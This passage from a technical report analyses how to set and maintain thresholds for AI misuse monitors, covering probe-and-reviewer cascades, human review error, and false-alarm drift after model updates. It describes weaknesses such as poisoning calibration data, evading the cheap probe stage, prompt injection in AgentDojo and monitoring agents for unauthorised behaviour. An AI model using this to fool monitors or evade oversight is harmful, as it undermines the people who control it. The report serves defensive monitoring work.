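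Under Bashari and colleagues' theory, the operator can check up to α(*m* + 1) items. For a million conversations at the running example's limit, that is 192 items, which cost $960 to check at $5 each. If harmful conversations are as rare as the operator believes, reviewers should find about eight among the 192. If they find a hundred, the set is badly contaminated and they need to keep reading.

An attacker could also contaminate the set on purpose. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for people who try to copy a model by sending it many queries. When attackers' queries made up 1% of the reference data, detection in the hardest setting fell from 59.7% to 31.0%, while the FPR stayed at 1.1%. In the running example, if an attacker planted 1,000 harmful conversations in a sample of a million, the monitor would catch 19 a day instead of 80,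 and an operator that watched only the false-alarm rate wouldn't notice the drop.

### Gao's audit of four monitors

In October 2026, Gao reported an audit that applied the rank rule to activation monitors on four tasks:

- **High-stakes messages**, from McKenzie and colleagues' benchmark.
- **Refusals**, where the monitor predicts whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request.
- **AgentDojo**, where a tool returns text containing planted instructions and the monitor predicts whether an agent built on Qwen2.5 7B will carry them out.
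- **ST-WebAgentBench**, where the monitor predicts whether an agent will fail a task in customer-management software.

For each task, Gao compared a probe, a monitor that used only visible information such as the text, and a joint monitor that combined the two. Gao set thresholds at 95% confidence for FPR budgets of 5% and 10%, then measured the results on separate test data. To pass, a monitor needed a TPR of at least 80% at both budgets. The joint monitors did as follows:

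| Task | Benign calibration units | AUROC | TPR at the 5% budget (actual FPR) | TPR at the 10% budget (actual FPR) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High-stakes messages | 69 | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20.0%) |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

None of them passed, but the probes were still useful on two tasks. At the 5% budget, adding the probe to the visible information raised the TPR from 38% to 64% for high-stakes messages and from 61% to 72% for refusals. On AgentDojo, adding it didn't help.

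The probe that had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 unsafe cases was another AgentDojo monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request. The two results are not fully comparable, because Gao calculated the AUROC on single attempts but applied the threshold to the highest score in ten attempts at the same case. But even at the 10% budget, the probe caught only four of the 38. Gao's main AgentDojo probe, which read only the last token, had an AUROC of 0.80 and caught two at the 5% budget.

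### Too few data, overlapping tails and unrepresentative data

The monitors failed for three different reasons, which call for different remedies.

ST-WebAgentBench had 23 benign units for calibration, fewer than the 59 needed for a 5% budget or the 29 needed for 10%, so Gao's procedure set an infinite threshold and the monitors raised no alarms. Gao reports this as an abstention, since an FPR of zero would look like a success. The high-stakes monitor had 69 units, so only the highest benign score could serve as the threshold for the 5% budget, and the joint monitor raised about an eighth of the false alarms the budget permitted. More benign data would probably have allowed a lower threshold and a higher TPR.

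For refusals at the 5% budget, the main problem was that the highest benign scores overlapped with the harmful scores, where "harmful" means that the model went on to refuse. There were enough data to put the threshold at the 12th-highest score. Even when Gao dropped the confidence requirement and aimed directly for an FPR of 5%, the probe's TPR reached only 75%. Using more of the available data for calibration didn't solve the problem. An operator would need a score that separates the two groups better, or a larger budget for false alarms.

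On AgentDojo at the 10% budget, the calibration data didn't represent the test data. The probe's threshold had an upper confidence bound of 8.9% on its false-alarm rate, but the probe flagged 14 of 75 benign test cases, or 18.7%. The joint monitor and the one that used only visible information each flagged 15, or 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms from the probe would have been about 0.2%, so the excess was almost certainly not due to chance. More calibration data of the same kind would only have made the operator more confident in an estimate that was wrong for the test data.

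Other studies have found similar or larger shifts. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set the thresholds of several text classifiers and probes to flag 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from one collection of real chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of benign prompts from another collection. With 10,000 prompts, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate would have been about 1.2%, so sampling error can't explain the difference. The same relative increase in the running example would raise false alarms from 1,920 a day to between 3,800 and 6,900. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) reports that a threshold that flagged about 1% of ordinary benign prompts flagged a third or more of reworded ones.

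The remedy is to calibrate on the service's own recent traffic and recalibrate when the traffic or the model changes. A low overall FPR can still hide a higher rate in one part of the traffic. At the 5% budget on AgentDojo, the monitor that used only visible information had an FPR of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging app Slack, where both of its false alarms occurred.

Gao's audit can't show how often activation monitors fail in general, because its four tasks are not a random sample and differ in what they predict and how. For high-stakes messages and refusals, Gao had already seen earlier results on the same benchmarks. About a fifth of the refusal test requests also appeared in the training data, though leaving them out changed the TPRs by only about one percentage point. The two agent tests used one layer of one 7B model, and each had slightly fewer test cases than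 Gao had required in advance (38 unsafe cases instead of 40 on AgentDojo, and 28 benign units instead of 29 on ST-WebAgentBench). The AgentDojo results depend heavily on treating ten attempts as one unit. At the 5% budget, the monitor that used only visible information caught 36% of unsafe cases with a single attempt per case, but only 5% with ten.

Gao didn't test attackers who adapt to the monitor. The budgets of 5% and 10% are also hundreds of times larger than the running example's. Even with the largest calibration set, which had 372 benign units, Gao couldn't have certified an FPR below 0.8%, a rate that would allow up to 80,000 false alarms a day.

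## Dividing the budget among probe, reviewing model and human

Gao's monitors each raised alarms based on a single score, and none caught 80% of cases with a false-alarm budget of 5%. The companies that have published their designs mostly use a probe instead as the first stage of a cascade, a chain of monitors in which one that is less expensive to run selects what a more expensive one examines. In the running example, the probe would score all 10 million conversations, a second language model would read those with high scores, and people would read those it flagged as suspicious.

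### How the error rates multiply

A conversation raises an alarm only if both automated stages flag it, so

$$\text{TPR} = \text{TPR}_1 \times \text{TPR}_{2|1}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \text{FPR}_1 \times \text{FPR}_{2|1}$$

The subscript 2|1 means the second stage's rate is measured only on the conversations that the first stage passed to it. This makes the equations exact, no matter how correlated the two stages are.

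Suppose the probe catches 95% of harmful conversations at an FPR of 2%. It passes on 95 harmful conversations and 199,998 benign ones. To end up with 80 harmful conversations, the reviewing model has to keep 80 of the 95, or 84.2%. To stay within 1,920 false alarms, it can keep at most 0.96% of the benign ones. If the operator holds half of the false-alarm allowance in reserve in case the traffic changes after launch, that limit drops to 0.48%. The whole budget for one day is then:

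| | Harmful conversations | Benign conversations | Share harmful | What the stage has to achieve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 1 in 100,000 | |
| Passed on by the probe | 95 | 199,998 | 1 in 2,100 | Keep 95% of harmful, 2% of benign |
| Passed on by the reviewing model | 80 | 960 | 1 in 13 | Keep 84.2% of harmful, 0.48% of benign |
| Confirmed by human reviewers | 80 | 0 | All | Make no mistakes |
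| Reserve for drift | 0 | 960 | | |
| Total allowance | 20 misses | 1,920 false alarms | | TPR of 80%, FPR of 0.0192% |

The last human requirement is obviously unrealistic, and the budget will need changing to allow for it.

The two kinds of error behave differently in a cascade. A later stage can remove the probe's false alarms, but it never sees the five harmful conversations that the probe missed. If the probe caught only 79%, a perfect model and perfect reviewers would still fall short of the target. So the probe's threshold should be lower than it would be if the probe worked alone, though lowering it also makes the next stage's job harder. A probe with these error rates has a d′ of 3.70 under the normal model, and the operator could run it at other thresholds:

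| Harmful conversations the probe keeps | Benign conversations it passes on | Harmful share the model has to keep | Benign share it may keep | d′ the model needs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 85% | 39,000 | 94.1% | 2.5% | 3.53 |
| 90% | 78,000 | 88.9% | 1.2% | 3.47 |
| 95% | 200,000 | 84.2% | 0.48% | 3.59 |
| 98% | 500,000 | 81.6% | 0.19% | 3.79 |

(The last column assumes that the model's scores are normally distributed among the conversations it receives.)

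The reviewing model's task is easiest when the probe keeps about 90% of the conversations it should catch, and the model would also have far fewer conversations to read than at 95%. But the probe then uses up half of the permitted misses. Keeping 95% leaves more of them for the later stages.

Either way, each stage needs a d′ of about 3.5 to 3.7, which is lower than the 4.39 for a single monitor but still demanding. If harmful conversations were as hard to detect as McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes ones, their probe would have to forward about 31% of benign traffic for review to catch 95% of harmful conversations.

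### Testing the second stage on what it will receive

It would be a mistake to measure the reviewing model's error rates on ordinary traffic and multiply them by the probe's. The benign conversations that a cyberattack probe flags come disproportionately from penetration testers, security students and people pasting in exploit code, and the reviewing model may well flag them too.

Suppose the two scores have a correlation of 0.5 among benign conversations. A model that flags 0.48% of all benign traffic would then flag about 6% of what the probe passes on, producing nearly 12,000 false alarms a day instead of 960. The same correlation among harmful conversations would raise the share that the model keeps from 84.2% to about 86%, which is far too little to make up for the extra false alarms.

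Kramár and colleagues report separate results for ordinary and security-related prompts, which show how large the effect could be. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts, which is below its limit of 0.48%, but 14.1% of harmless cybersecurity questions. It would exceed the limit if more than about 1.3% of the benign conversations it received were like those questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 0.2% and 6.7%, so it would stay within the limit until such questions made up about 4.3% of benign conversations. But Pro caught only 84.0% of short attacks, just under the 84.2% that the budget requires, and it missed a larger share of the attacks spread over several turns.

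Neither model could easily be adjusted to fit a strict limit, because in these tests both gave a verdict without a score. An operator with such a limit needs a reviewing model that outputs a score, so that the operator can set a threshold by the rank rule.

The reviewing model doesn't have to read much for this test. Certifying a rate of 0.48% at 95% confidence takes at least 623 benign conversations that the probe has passed on to the reviewing model. To find them, the operator would have to run the probe on about 31,000 benign conversations, the same number needed to certify the whole cascade at 0.0096%.

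The harmful examples also have to go through the probe first. Attacks that the probe misses shouldn't count for or against the reviewing model, but they do count against the cascade.

### Anthropic's cascades

Early evidence that a probe makes a good first stage comes from Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, who compared several cheap filters in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). All of them screened prompts about biological weapons for the same expensive second stage, a classifier as large as the model being protected. The filters included smaller language models, a copy of the large model with only its last layer retrained, and probes. The researchers calculated the cost as

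$$\text{cost} = \text{cost}_1 + f \times \text{cost}_2$$

where *f* is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. Harmful prompts are too rare to affect the bill.

The best probe, which used an exponential moving average, and the retrained layer both cut computation by more than a factor of ten without significantly worsening detection. When extra computation had to stay below 5% of the large model's, the probe was the best first stage because it adds almost none. Cunningham and colleagues put the probe's computation at 0.1% of the large model's, a figure they call illustrative because Anthropic keeps the real ones secret. Using that figure, a probe that passes 2% of traffic to the next stage would bring the total extra computation to about 2.1% of the large model's.

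In some cases the cascade did slightly better than the compute-intensive classifier alone, even though the filter was weaker. The researchers think this is because the filter and the classifier made different errors. A filter with a low threshold removes few harmful prompts, but it can remove many harmless ones that the classifier would have wrongly flagged.

That benefit may disappear when attackers target the system. An attacker who learns to get a low score from the probe avoids the stronger classifier, and the operator would see what was getting through only by randomly checking unflagged traffic. The people who wrote the attacks in this test had been targeting other classifiers and didn't know about the probes. The test's main measure covered FPRs between 0.1% and 10%, so even its strictest point was five times the running example's limit.

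Anthropic later had testers attack several complete systems directly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the following results, where a serious vulnerability is an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions:

| System | Extra computation, compared with the previous generation | Serious vulnerabilities found | Test queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
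| Previous generation, separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads the prompt and answer together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 |
| A small text classifier followed by a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 |
| A probe followed by a text classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 |

The third system was about as hard to break as the second, so there is no sign that adding a first stage weakened the system. But the first stage saved less compute than the table suggests, because a factor of three came from a more efficient second-stage classifier and a factor of less than two from the cascade itself. The small classifier used a third as much compute as the large one on the same traffic, but it read everything while the large one read only about 10%, so the small classifier accounted for 77% of the total compute.

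Replacing the first-stage classifier with a probe removes nearly all of that stage's computation. The probe passes 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier, so the average computation per conversation falls from about 0.43 of a large-classifier reading (a third for the first stage, plus a tenth for the traffic it passes on) to 0.055. Anthropic measured this eightfold saving. It puts the total additional computation at about 1%, down from 23.7% for its original system.

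The evidence that the last system is also harder to break is weak. At the third system's rate, testers would find an average of 1.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and one or none about half the time. Nobody found a single method that worked on all eight questions, which is somewhat more reassuring. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the third system either, but experts outside the programme did.

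The final design also keeps the probe's score after the first stage and averages it with the classifier's. With weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and a threshold of 0, a conversation with a probe score of −2 would be refused only if the classifier scored it above about 2.4, whereas one with a probe score of 3 would be refused unless the classifier scored it below about −3.7. The operator of such a cascade has to set the final threshold on the combined score, using only conversations that the probe passed to the classifier.

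The system refused 0.05% of live traffic, or about 0.9% of the queries that reached the second stage. That second figure is close to the 0.96% in the running example before the reserve. The overall rate is too high for the running example because Anthropic's probe sends nearly three times as much traffic to the second stage.

### Letting the probe decide the clear cases

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with two thresholds on the probe. Prompts that score below the lower one pass without further checks, prompts that score above the upper one count as attacks, and a language model judges only those in between. The false-positive rate is then

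$$\text{FPR} = \text{FPR}_{\text{high}} + m\times\text{FPR}_{2|\text{middle}}$$

where FPR<sub>high</sub> is the share of benign prompts above the upper threshold and *m* is the share in the middle.

The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64% alone, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 2.04%. Sending Flash the 8% of cases in the middle of the probe's score range brought the error below both. Beyond some point, sending Flash more cases made the results worse, presumably because its answers then replaced the probe's in cases where the probe was more reliable. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower error than Flash. That cascade probably used a different setting, since checking 8% of prompts of average length would cost about a twelfth as much as checking them all.

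The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, and the researchers advise caution about which method is best. They also used test results to find the best settings, although they varied only one quantity and don't consider this a problem. The cost saving is much better established than the accuracy gain.

Flash did better than Pro as the second stage at every level of cost, even though the comparison ignored the cost of Pro's reasoning, so a more capable model is not necessarily a better reviewer. But Pro did better on false alarms about cybersecurity, which count for little in the weighted error. An operator whose probe passes on mostly cybersecurity conversations could therefore find Pro the better choice.

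The upper threshold lets the probe raise alarms that Flash would have dismissed. This could help with known jailbreaks, which the selected probe caught more often than Flash did. It is less likely to help with attacks rewritten as stories, on which the probe did worse than Flash. The cascade catches such an attack only if the probe's score is at least high enough to send it to Flash.

Direct alarms would be hard to certify in the running example. If the operator allotted them a tenth of its budget of 960 false alarms, the upper threshold would need an FPR of 0.00096%, and certifying that would take at least 312,000 benign conversations. It would probably be simpler to have the reviewing model read every conversation that scores above the lower threshold and still give the probe's score some weight in the final decision, as Anthropic does.

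### Longer chains

OpenAI's internal monitoring, which the company described on October 29, 2026, has more stages. It is meant to detect misalignment and unauthorised behaviour by the company's agents early enough for people to intervene. Activation probes are Layer 0, a model-based reviewer is Layer 1, an investigative agent is Layer 2 and an automated investigation is Layer 3, followed by a human response.

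Additional stages make it easier to remove false alarms. With four automated stages in the running example, each could pass on nearly 10% of the benign conversations it received, and only 960 of the 10 million would reach a person. But each stage would have to keep 94.6% of the harmful conversations it received. If each kept 90%, only 66 of the 100 harmful conversations would reach a person. The later stages receive so few cases that they can examine each one much more thoroughly, so it makes sense to allocate most of the permitted misses to the early stages.

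A model can also check its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude's assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm involved and whether Claude refused. It also includes a one-sentence explanation and a priority score for human review. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to read the instruction and write a few tokens.

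At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labeled high-priority. These figures measure agreement with the other classifier, which also makes errors. If they are accurate, self-assessment can't be the first stage in the running example unless the operator cares only about high-priority cases, because 78% is below the 80% target. For high-priority cases alone, the next stage would have to keep 85% of the harmful conversations it receives and, with the reserve, at most 0.96% of the benign ones.

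Self-assessment could also go between the probe and a separate reviewing model, but the operator would have to remeasure its error rates on what the probe passes on. A user who has talked the model into helping may also have convinced it that the request is legitimate, in which case the model's refusal and its self-assessment would fail together. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that since June self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

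An alarm can lead to a retry on a less capable model instead of human review or a flat refusal. OpenAI serves GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra with activation classifiers that watch the model in sensitive areas and can intervene. It acknowledges that its safeguards obstruct some innocent users, and lets people in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex easily retry a prompt on a less capable model. If this makes a false alarm less harmful, the cost rule gives a lower threshold. For the same reason, false alarms that lead to a retry should have a separate allowance from those that take a reviewer's time.

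### Human reviewers as a stage with errors

In the budget above, the probe and the reviewing model use up all 20 allowed misses, so the human reviewers would have to recognise every harmful conversation they see, and they probably won't. Axelsson worried that people would stop believing an alarm that was usually false, and experiments on visual search suggest that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

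In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a simplified version of airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 1 in 10 did, and 30% when 1 in 100 did.

In the running example, 80 of the 1,040 conversations that reach reviewers each day are harmful, or 7.7%. If the reviewers missed 16% of them, the system would catch 67 harmful conversations instead of 80. The reviewing model would have to send them 95.2 harmful conversations a day to make up for this, but it receives only 95. The operator would have to lower the probe's threshold as well:

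| Share of harmful conversations that reviewers miss | Share the model has to keep if the probe keeps 95% | Share the model has to keep if the probe keeps 98% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 84.2% | 81.6% |
| 5% | 88.6% | 85.9% |
| 10% | 93.6% | 90.7% |
| 16% | Impossible | 97.2% |

Lowering the same probe's threshold to catch 98% of harmful conversations also sends 500,000 benign ones to the reviewing model. The reviewing model can then pass only 0.19% of those benign conversations on to human reviewers.

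The figures from picture searches may not apply to reviewing conversations. A volunteer glances at a picture for a few seconds, whereas a reviewer can spend several minutes on a conversation and may have a model's explanation of what to look for. But if reviewers tend to accept the explanation without reading the conversation closely, they will repeat the model's mistakes. An operator can test for this by hiding the explanation in a random sample of cases and comparing decisions made with and without it.

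Further experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, published in 2007, suggest that retraining can help reviewers. When targets were rare, people could still tell them apart from other objects about as well as before, but they raised their threshold for saying they had found one. Several attempts to correct this failed. Short periods of retraining, in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they had been right, helped them keep a better threshold when targets became rare again.

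An operator could do something similar by planting known harmful conversations in the queue and telling reviewers afterwards how they did. Adding 160 a day would raise the harmful share from 7.7% to 20% and cost $800 a day at $5 a review. It would also measure the reviewers' miss rate. If they miss 10%, one day of planted cases gives an estimate accurate to within about 5 percentage points, and a week of them narrows that to about 2. But the planted cases have to look like the real ones. If they are all crude requests for malware, reviewers may do well on them while missing subtler attacks.

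A second person could also read every conversation that the first reviewer dismisses. The staff can handle 2,000 reviews a day, and the cascade sends them only 1,040 if nobody draws on the reserve. Second readings would bring the total to about 2,010. If each reviewer misses 16% of the attacks they read and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair misses 2.6%. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, which seems more likely because some attacks are hard for anyone to recognise, the pair misses 9.3%. This is still an improvement, but it leaves no capacity for extra false alarms if the traffic changes. It may be better to limit second readings to the conversations with the highest scores.

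Reviewers can also wrongly confirm a false alarm, which may matter more than a false alarm from a probe if it leads the company to close someone's account. Wrongly confirming 1% of the 960 false alarms would affect about 10 innocent users a day. At 5% it would affect 48, so more than a third of the people the company acted against would be innocent even if reviewers caught all 80 harmful conversations. If suspicion from either of two reviewers is enough to confirm a case, they will catch more attacks but also confirm more false alarms. The company could therefore let either reviewer keep a case open, but require both to agree before it closes an account.

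## Keeping the budget valid after deployment

The error rates an operator measures for each stage hold only for the model and traffic used in the measurement. When users bring new tasks or the company replaces the model, the scores shift but the threshold stays the same.

### How a threshold drifts while AUROC stays still

The single monitor with a d′ of 4.39 has a threshold 3.55 standard deviations above the average benign score. If a model update raises every score, harmful and benign, by half a standard deviation, the FPR rises from 0.0192% to 0.114%. False alarms increase from 1,920 to 11,400 a day, and the monitor catches 91 harmful conversations instead of 80. If the update lowers every score by the same amount, false alarms drop to about 260 a day, but the monitor catches only 63 harmful conversations.

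The AUROC is 0.999 in all three cases, because moving or stretching all the scores together doesn't change their order.

A shift in traffic can change the FPR even if the model stays the same. In the earlier example, 2% of benign conversations score one standard deviation higher than the rest, which adds about 1,000 false alarms a day but lowers the AUROC by less than 0.0002.

### What 16 model updates did to a fixed threshold

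The best measurements of this problem come from Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and then replaced the model with a later public version while keeping the probe, threshold and test prompts the same. All the models were open and had at most 9 billion parameters.

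Shire and Kim studied 16 updates in two phases. Six of the seven updates in the first phase turned a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model, and the seventh replaced one base model with a newer one. The nine updates in the second phase were mostly new versions of chat models or single steps in training one. They tested two of the first-phase updates on two datasets each, which brought the total to 18 results, which they call cells. For each cell, they trained five probes and split the benign prompts 1,000 times into a part that set the threshold and a part that tested it.

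The FPR at least doubled in eight of the nine first-phase cells. In the second phase it at least doubled in two cells and fell by more than half in one. These are some of the results:

| Update | FPR after the update, as a multiple of the FPR before | TPR before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
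| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37%, 43% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B chat, last training step | 1.06 | 83%, 84% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

(The last two rows use an easier dataset, so their TPRs aren't comparable with the others. The multiples average the ratios from all the splits.)

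In the worst case, shown in the first row, the average FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC fell by 0.0058, and no other cell's AUROC changed by more. If scores are normally distributed and their spread stays the same, a score shift large enough to raise the FPR that much would give the running example about 120,000 false alarms a day.

The last row is more worrying, even though it was the only case of its kind. The monitor lost half its detections, and the only sign would have been fewer alarms, which a busy review team might well welcome.

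The two phases also differed in their data and in how the model received the prompts, so Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference in results to the kind of update. The results therefore don't establish that updating a chat model is usually safe. Shire and Kim do cite an anonymous study with a similar pattern, in which updates to already trained chat models moved a 5% threshold less than updates to base models did.

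An average can also hide a change for particular users. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the overall FPR rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged harmless prompts that sound dangerous 2.2 times as often. A penetration tester, who often sends such prompts, would notice the change much sooner than an operator monitoring the overall FPR.

Shire and Kim also trained Mistral 7B further on small datasets to see which kinds of training disrupt the threshold. Safety examples disrupted it 5.5 to 5.8 times as much as general instructions, measured on a logarithmic scale. Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training moving benign prompts towards the probe's harmful side. The disruption was largest after 25 training steps and smaller after 400, so the check is needed even after a small update. However, they did only one training run for each dataset.

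### The mean and spread of benign scores

Most of the change comes down to two numbers. Let *μ*<sub>0</sub> and *σ*<sub>0</sub> be the mean and standard deviation of benign scores before the update, and *μ*<sub>1</sub> and *σ*<sub>1</sub> the same quantities afterwards. Shire and Kim's model moves and stretches every old score *x* to match:

$$\tilde{x} = \mu_1 + (x-\mu_0)\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

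They then count how many of the adjusted scores exceed the old threshold. In the second phase they tested this at several layers, which gave 63 cases, and recorded their predictions before they had the evaluation scores. The model's predictions of the change in the FPR were within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of the cases, and in 77% of the 22 cases where the FPR had really changed. Adjusting only for the mean was that accurate in 41% of those 22 cases, so the spread matters too. The model needs scores from after the update, so it can be used to explain a change but not to forecast one.

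A given shift in benign scores raises the FPR by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. Suppose an update raises the benign mean by 0.3 standard deviations and widens the spread by 10%. If the scores are normal, a threshold set for an FPR of 5% then flags 2.2 times as many benign conversations as before, and one set for 1% flags 3.3 times as many. A threshold set for the running example's 0.0192% flags eight times as many, or about 15,600 a day. Shire and Kim found a similar pattern, with the FPR doubling in ten of the 18 cells at a 1% target and in five at a 5% target. They tested nothing stricter than 1%.

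The operator can repair the threshold by keeping the benign prompts that set it, running them through the updated model, and setting a new threshold from the new scores. With 1,000 stored prompts and no new labels, this returned the FPR to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target on average in each of the nine first-phase cells.

However, a new threshold doesn't restore lost detection. On the worst-affected Mistral update, the TPR was 40% before the update and 35% at the new threshold. In most of the other first-phase cells, the TPR at the new threshold was about as high as before the update, or higher.

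### Why Duan reached a different verdict

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, asked the same question but used AUROC to answer it. A probe counted as stale if its AUROC fell by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70. Duan tested probes for four properties on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, at six layers and with five seeds, under 12 kinds of update. That gave 2,520 completed cases.

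Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, caused a drop of 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, caused such a drop in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes for personal information degraded most and probes related to refusals least. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found a similar pattern on Qwen2.5 3B. Ordinary probes lost 8 to 10 points of AUROC after the model was fine-tuned on refusals, and quantisation alone caused no comparable loss.

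None of Shire and Kim's 18 cells was stale by Duan's criteria. Across every layer in their first phase, a rule based on those criteria flagged only 2% of the cases in which the false positive rate (FPR) had doubled or halved. A check that counted how many stored benign prompts scored above the old threshold flagged 94% of those cases and correctly cleared 89% of the cases without such a change.

The disagreement is therefore partly about what to measure. Duan tested whether harmful prompts still score above benign ones, and an operator with a fixed threshold also needs to know what the scores are. But Duan also found losses in ranking that Shire and Kim mostly didn't. Fine-tuning lowered the median AUROC by about 0.04 in Duan's tests and by about 0.01 in theirs. Duan's probes read only the last token, and the results included every layer tested, whereas Shire and Kim averaged over tokens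 and reported the layer that had worked best before the update. These differences could explain some of the gap, but the models, tasks and training data also differed, and Shire and Kim call the gap unexplained.

AUROC also understates the loss of performance in Duan's results. For high-stakes conversations, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the median TPR at an FPR of 1% fell by 12 percentage points. The 12-point drop is a rough estimate because the test sets had about 150 benign examples, so an FPR of 1% is only one or two false alarms.

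The two studies recommend different repairs. Duan recommends realignment, which runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and gives the mapped activations to the old probe. In a separate grid of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them by Duan's standard, which was to recover half of the lost AUROC or get back above 0.70. Probes retrained on the new activations typically recovered 98% of the loss, so the new activations still contained the information and the old probe's direction was slightly wrong.

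Shire and Kim tried realignment without changing the threshold. It preserved the AUROC, but the FPR was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one way of fitting the map, and in 13 of 27 with another. Realignment can fix a probe that no longer ranks conversations well, but the operator still has to set a new threshold afterwards.

### A routine for updates and changing traffic

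An operator can combine these findings into a routine. Before each update goes live, it should:

1. Run the stored benign conversations through the new model and count how many exceed the old threshold.
2. Set a new threshold by the rank rule and certify it again.
3. Run stored harmful conversations through the new model and measure the TPR at the new threshold.
4. If the TPR is too low, realign or retrain the probe, then repeat the first three steps.

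Fine-tuning, quantisation and changes to the system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes every conversation) should all count as updates. In three of the updates Shire and Kim studied, the text around the user's prompt changed along with the weights, so they couldn't separate the effects of the two changes.

The benign set has to be large. The minimum sample for certifying the running example's limit is about 15,600 conversations. On that many, a monitor exactly at the limit would raise three false alarms on average, and one at twice the limit would raise six. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. With a million conversations, the averages are 192 and 384. Estimating the FPR from the mean and spread of the scores takes less data, but it assumes the scores follow a normal curve far out in the tail, where that assumption is least reliable.

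Certifying more often increases the number of thresholds likely to exceed the limit. If the operator updates the model every week and certifies each new threshold at 95% confidence, up to two or three of the year's 52 thresholds will exceed the limit on average. At 99% confidence, up to about one threshold will exceed it every two years.

Stored conversations have another weakness if the probe reads the model's answers, because the old model wrote those answers. The new model should answer the stored prompts itself, and the probe should score the new answers. It may be impossible to reproduce a session in which an agent spent an hour working in someone's files. If so, the operator will have to try the update on a small share of live traffic instead.

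The harmful set can be much smaller, because each case is compared with itself before and after an update. Suppose the monitor caught 80 of 100 stored cases before an update and 70 afterwards. If it now misses 12 that it used to catch and catches two that it used to miss, a split that uneven would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The cases shouldn't all come from past alarms, since the monitor caught every one of those. The set should also include attacks written by testers and misses found in other ways. Every rate measured this way can become invalid if the model is trained against its monitor, or if a user or the model deliberately evades it.

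These checks can't detect a change in the users, because the stored conversations come from earlier users. To detect one, the operator has to chart the alarm rate. In the cascade from the running example, the probe passes on about 200,000 conversations a day, the reviewing model sends 1,040 of them to people, and people confirm up to 80. Chance alone gives the daily count of 1,040 a standard deviation of about 32 (its square root), and real traffic will vary more, for example between weekdays and weekends. A reasonable rule is to investigate any day whose count is more than three standard deviations from the normal figure for that day of the week. The normal figure should come from the period when the operator certified the threshold, because a slow drift may never trigger the rule if the figure comes from last month.

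The number of confirmed cases helps explain a change in the number of alarms. If alarms double and confirmed cases stay at 80, benign traffic has probably drifted. If both double, there are probably more attacks. If both fall, the attackers may have left, or the monitor may have stopped detecting them. The stored harmful cases can help determine which.

Automatically adjusting the threshold until the alarm rate returns to normal can make the monitor miss more attacks when attacks become more common. Shire and Kim tested a repair that, after a model update, reset the threshold to flag the same share of traffic as before. It worked if the share of harmful prompts stayed at 1%. When that share rose to 5%, the TPR fell to between 20% and 32%, because the extra attacks raised the alarm rate and the repair raised the threshold to compensate. The effect would be smaller in the running example because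 harmful conversations are so rare. A tenfold increase in attacks would lower the TPR there by about four points, but raising the threshold would still be the wrong response.

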